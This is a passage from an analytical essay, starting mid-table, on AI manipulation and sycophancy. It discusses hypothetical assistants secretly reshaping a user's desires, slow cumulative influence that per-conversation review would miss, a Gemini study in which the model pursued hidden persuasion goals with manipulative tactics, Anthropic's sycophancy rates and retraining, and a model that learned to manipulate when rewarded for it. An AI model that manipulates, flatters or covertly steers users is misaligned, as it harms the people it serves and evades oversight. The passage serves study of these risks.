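| Soothes Alice's worries while she eats badly | Induced feelings | Conflicts with its stance on enabling unhealthy patterns | Could apply if the assistant is deceptive and her health suffers badly |
| Talks Ana out of the violin over a year | Edited desires | Depends on the methods and on what she would endorse | Probably doesn't apply, for lack of significant harm |
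| Praises Ana's bad playing to please her | Won approval | Conflicts with its rule on sycophancy | Probably doesn't apply |
| Secretly makes Ana more sociable | Imposed improvement | Conflicts with its rules on manipulation and paternalism | Probably doesn't apply if her life goes well by the usual measures |

The requirement of significant harm excludes trivial cases, such as an advertisement that exaggerates a little. But it also means a court needs some view of what is good for a person. If an AI has secretly changed Ana and left her content, she will deny that it harmed her, even though she has the best claim to be its victim.

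### Changes too slow to notice

A slow change may not break a rule in any single conversation. Suppose Ana's assistant lowers her interest in the violin by 0.1 points a day on a 100-point scale, and these effects add up. After a year her interest has fallen by 36.5 points, but a reviewer who read any one conversation would probably find nothing wrong.

An experiment on single conversations would be very unlikely to detect this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two groups, researchers need roughly

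$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's scores. If $\sigma$ is 20, detecting the effect of one conversation takes 640,000 people per group. Detecting the effect of the whole year would take fewer than ten per group. The example assumes that the effects accumulate, which may be wrong, since most of the effect of AI persuasion measured so far has faded within months. But only a study that follows people over time can find out.

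### Two tests of current models

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies in which Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement, discussed it with the model for at least five turns, and gave their opinion again. They then had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. Instead of talking to the model, a comparison group read cards that also favoured one side.

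In every conversation, Gemini had a hidden goal of moving the participant towards a particular option. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they hadn't.

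The extra manipulation often made no difference to the outcome. In the policy studies, both versions influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but the two versions didn't differ significantly. People's beliefs tended to change less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations that vilified a group. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for how many they tested. So a developer who counts manipulative phrases can't assume that fewer phrases mean less influence.

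Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on health. When it wasn't instructed to manipulate, it strengthened people's existing preferences about supplements less than the cards did. Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests its model on British voters would therefore learn little about its effect on Indian patients. Simulated participants were also a poor substitute for real ones, since conversations with them contained more manipulative tactics.

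Gemini always had a hidden goal in these tests, so the 8.8% doesn't estimate how often it manipulates people in ordinary use. The measures of influence also don't distinguish people whom Gemini persuaded with good evidence from people it tricked. Participants made choices about invented funds and supplements, or considered policies, in a single session. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that Google DeepMind is still exploring ethical ways to test influence on deeply held personal beliefs.

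Anthropic looked for sycophancy in real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The company reported sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

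Anthropic then identified the situations in which Claude was most likely to be sycophantic about relationships and built artificial training examples from them. It trained Claude Opus 4.7 on these examples, and the model was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved on other subjects.

That is a substantial improvement, though Anthropic was assessing its own product. If the earlier rate for relationships was about 25%, halving it still leaves one relationship conversation in eight. The criteria also describe only Claude's replies, not their effects on the people who read them. An assistant that disagreed with Ana frankly and often would pass even if it steered her towards things that are easier to provide.

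### Rules, dispositions and constraints

A written rule describes how a developer wants a system to behave. Training can give the system a tendency to behave that way, but strong enough pressure can overcome it. A hard constraint removes an option, so the system can't take it however much that would improve its results on other objectives.

A rule is weak evidence of how a model will behave. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite its rule against sycophancy.

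Anthropic's results are better evidence of a disposition. Training on examples about relationships also made the model less sycophantic on other subjects, which suggests that it learned something more general than approved answers about partners and parents. This fits Askell and colleagues' view that training a model in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on it. Some sycophancy remained, so the disposition is incomplete.

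Neither evaluation gives evidence of a constraint. When researchers told Gemini to manipulate people, it often did. King adds that the study didn't test the safeguards around the model's output, so members of the public might not get the same result.

Anthropic does use the term "hard constraints" in *Claude's new constitution*, but only for a few especially high-stakes behaviours in which Claude should never engage. These are still written rules that Anthropic has to train Claude to follow. Concern for users' well-being is left to Claude's judgement, to balance against their requests and their autonomy. This flexibility is useful because a rigid ban on influence would stop Charlie's chatbot from questioning his unhealthy patterns of thought. But a model that weighs manipulation against other considerations can sometimes choose to manipulate.

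Researchers can test whether a model has more than a disposition against manipulating people by rewarding a copy of it for manipulation and seeing whether it starts. Williams and colleagues in effect did this with simulated users, and their model began manipulating them despite its earlier safety training. Such retraining wouldn't change a filter outside the model, but a filter can block only the manipulation it detects.
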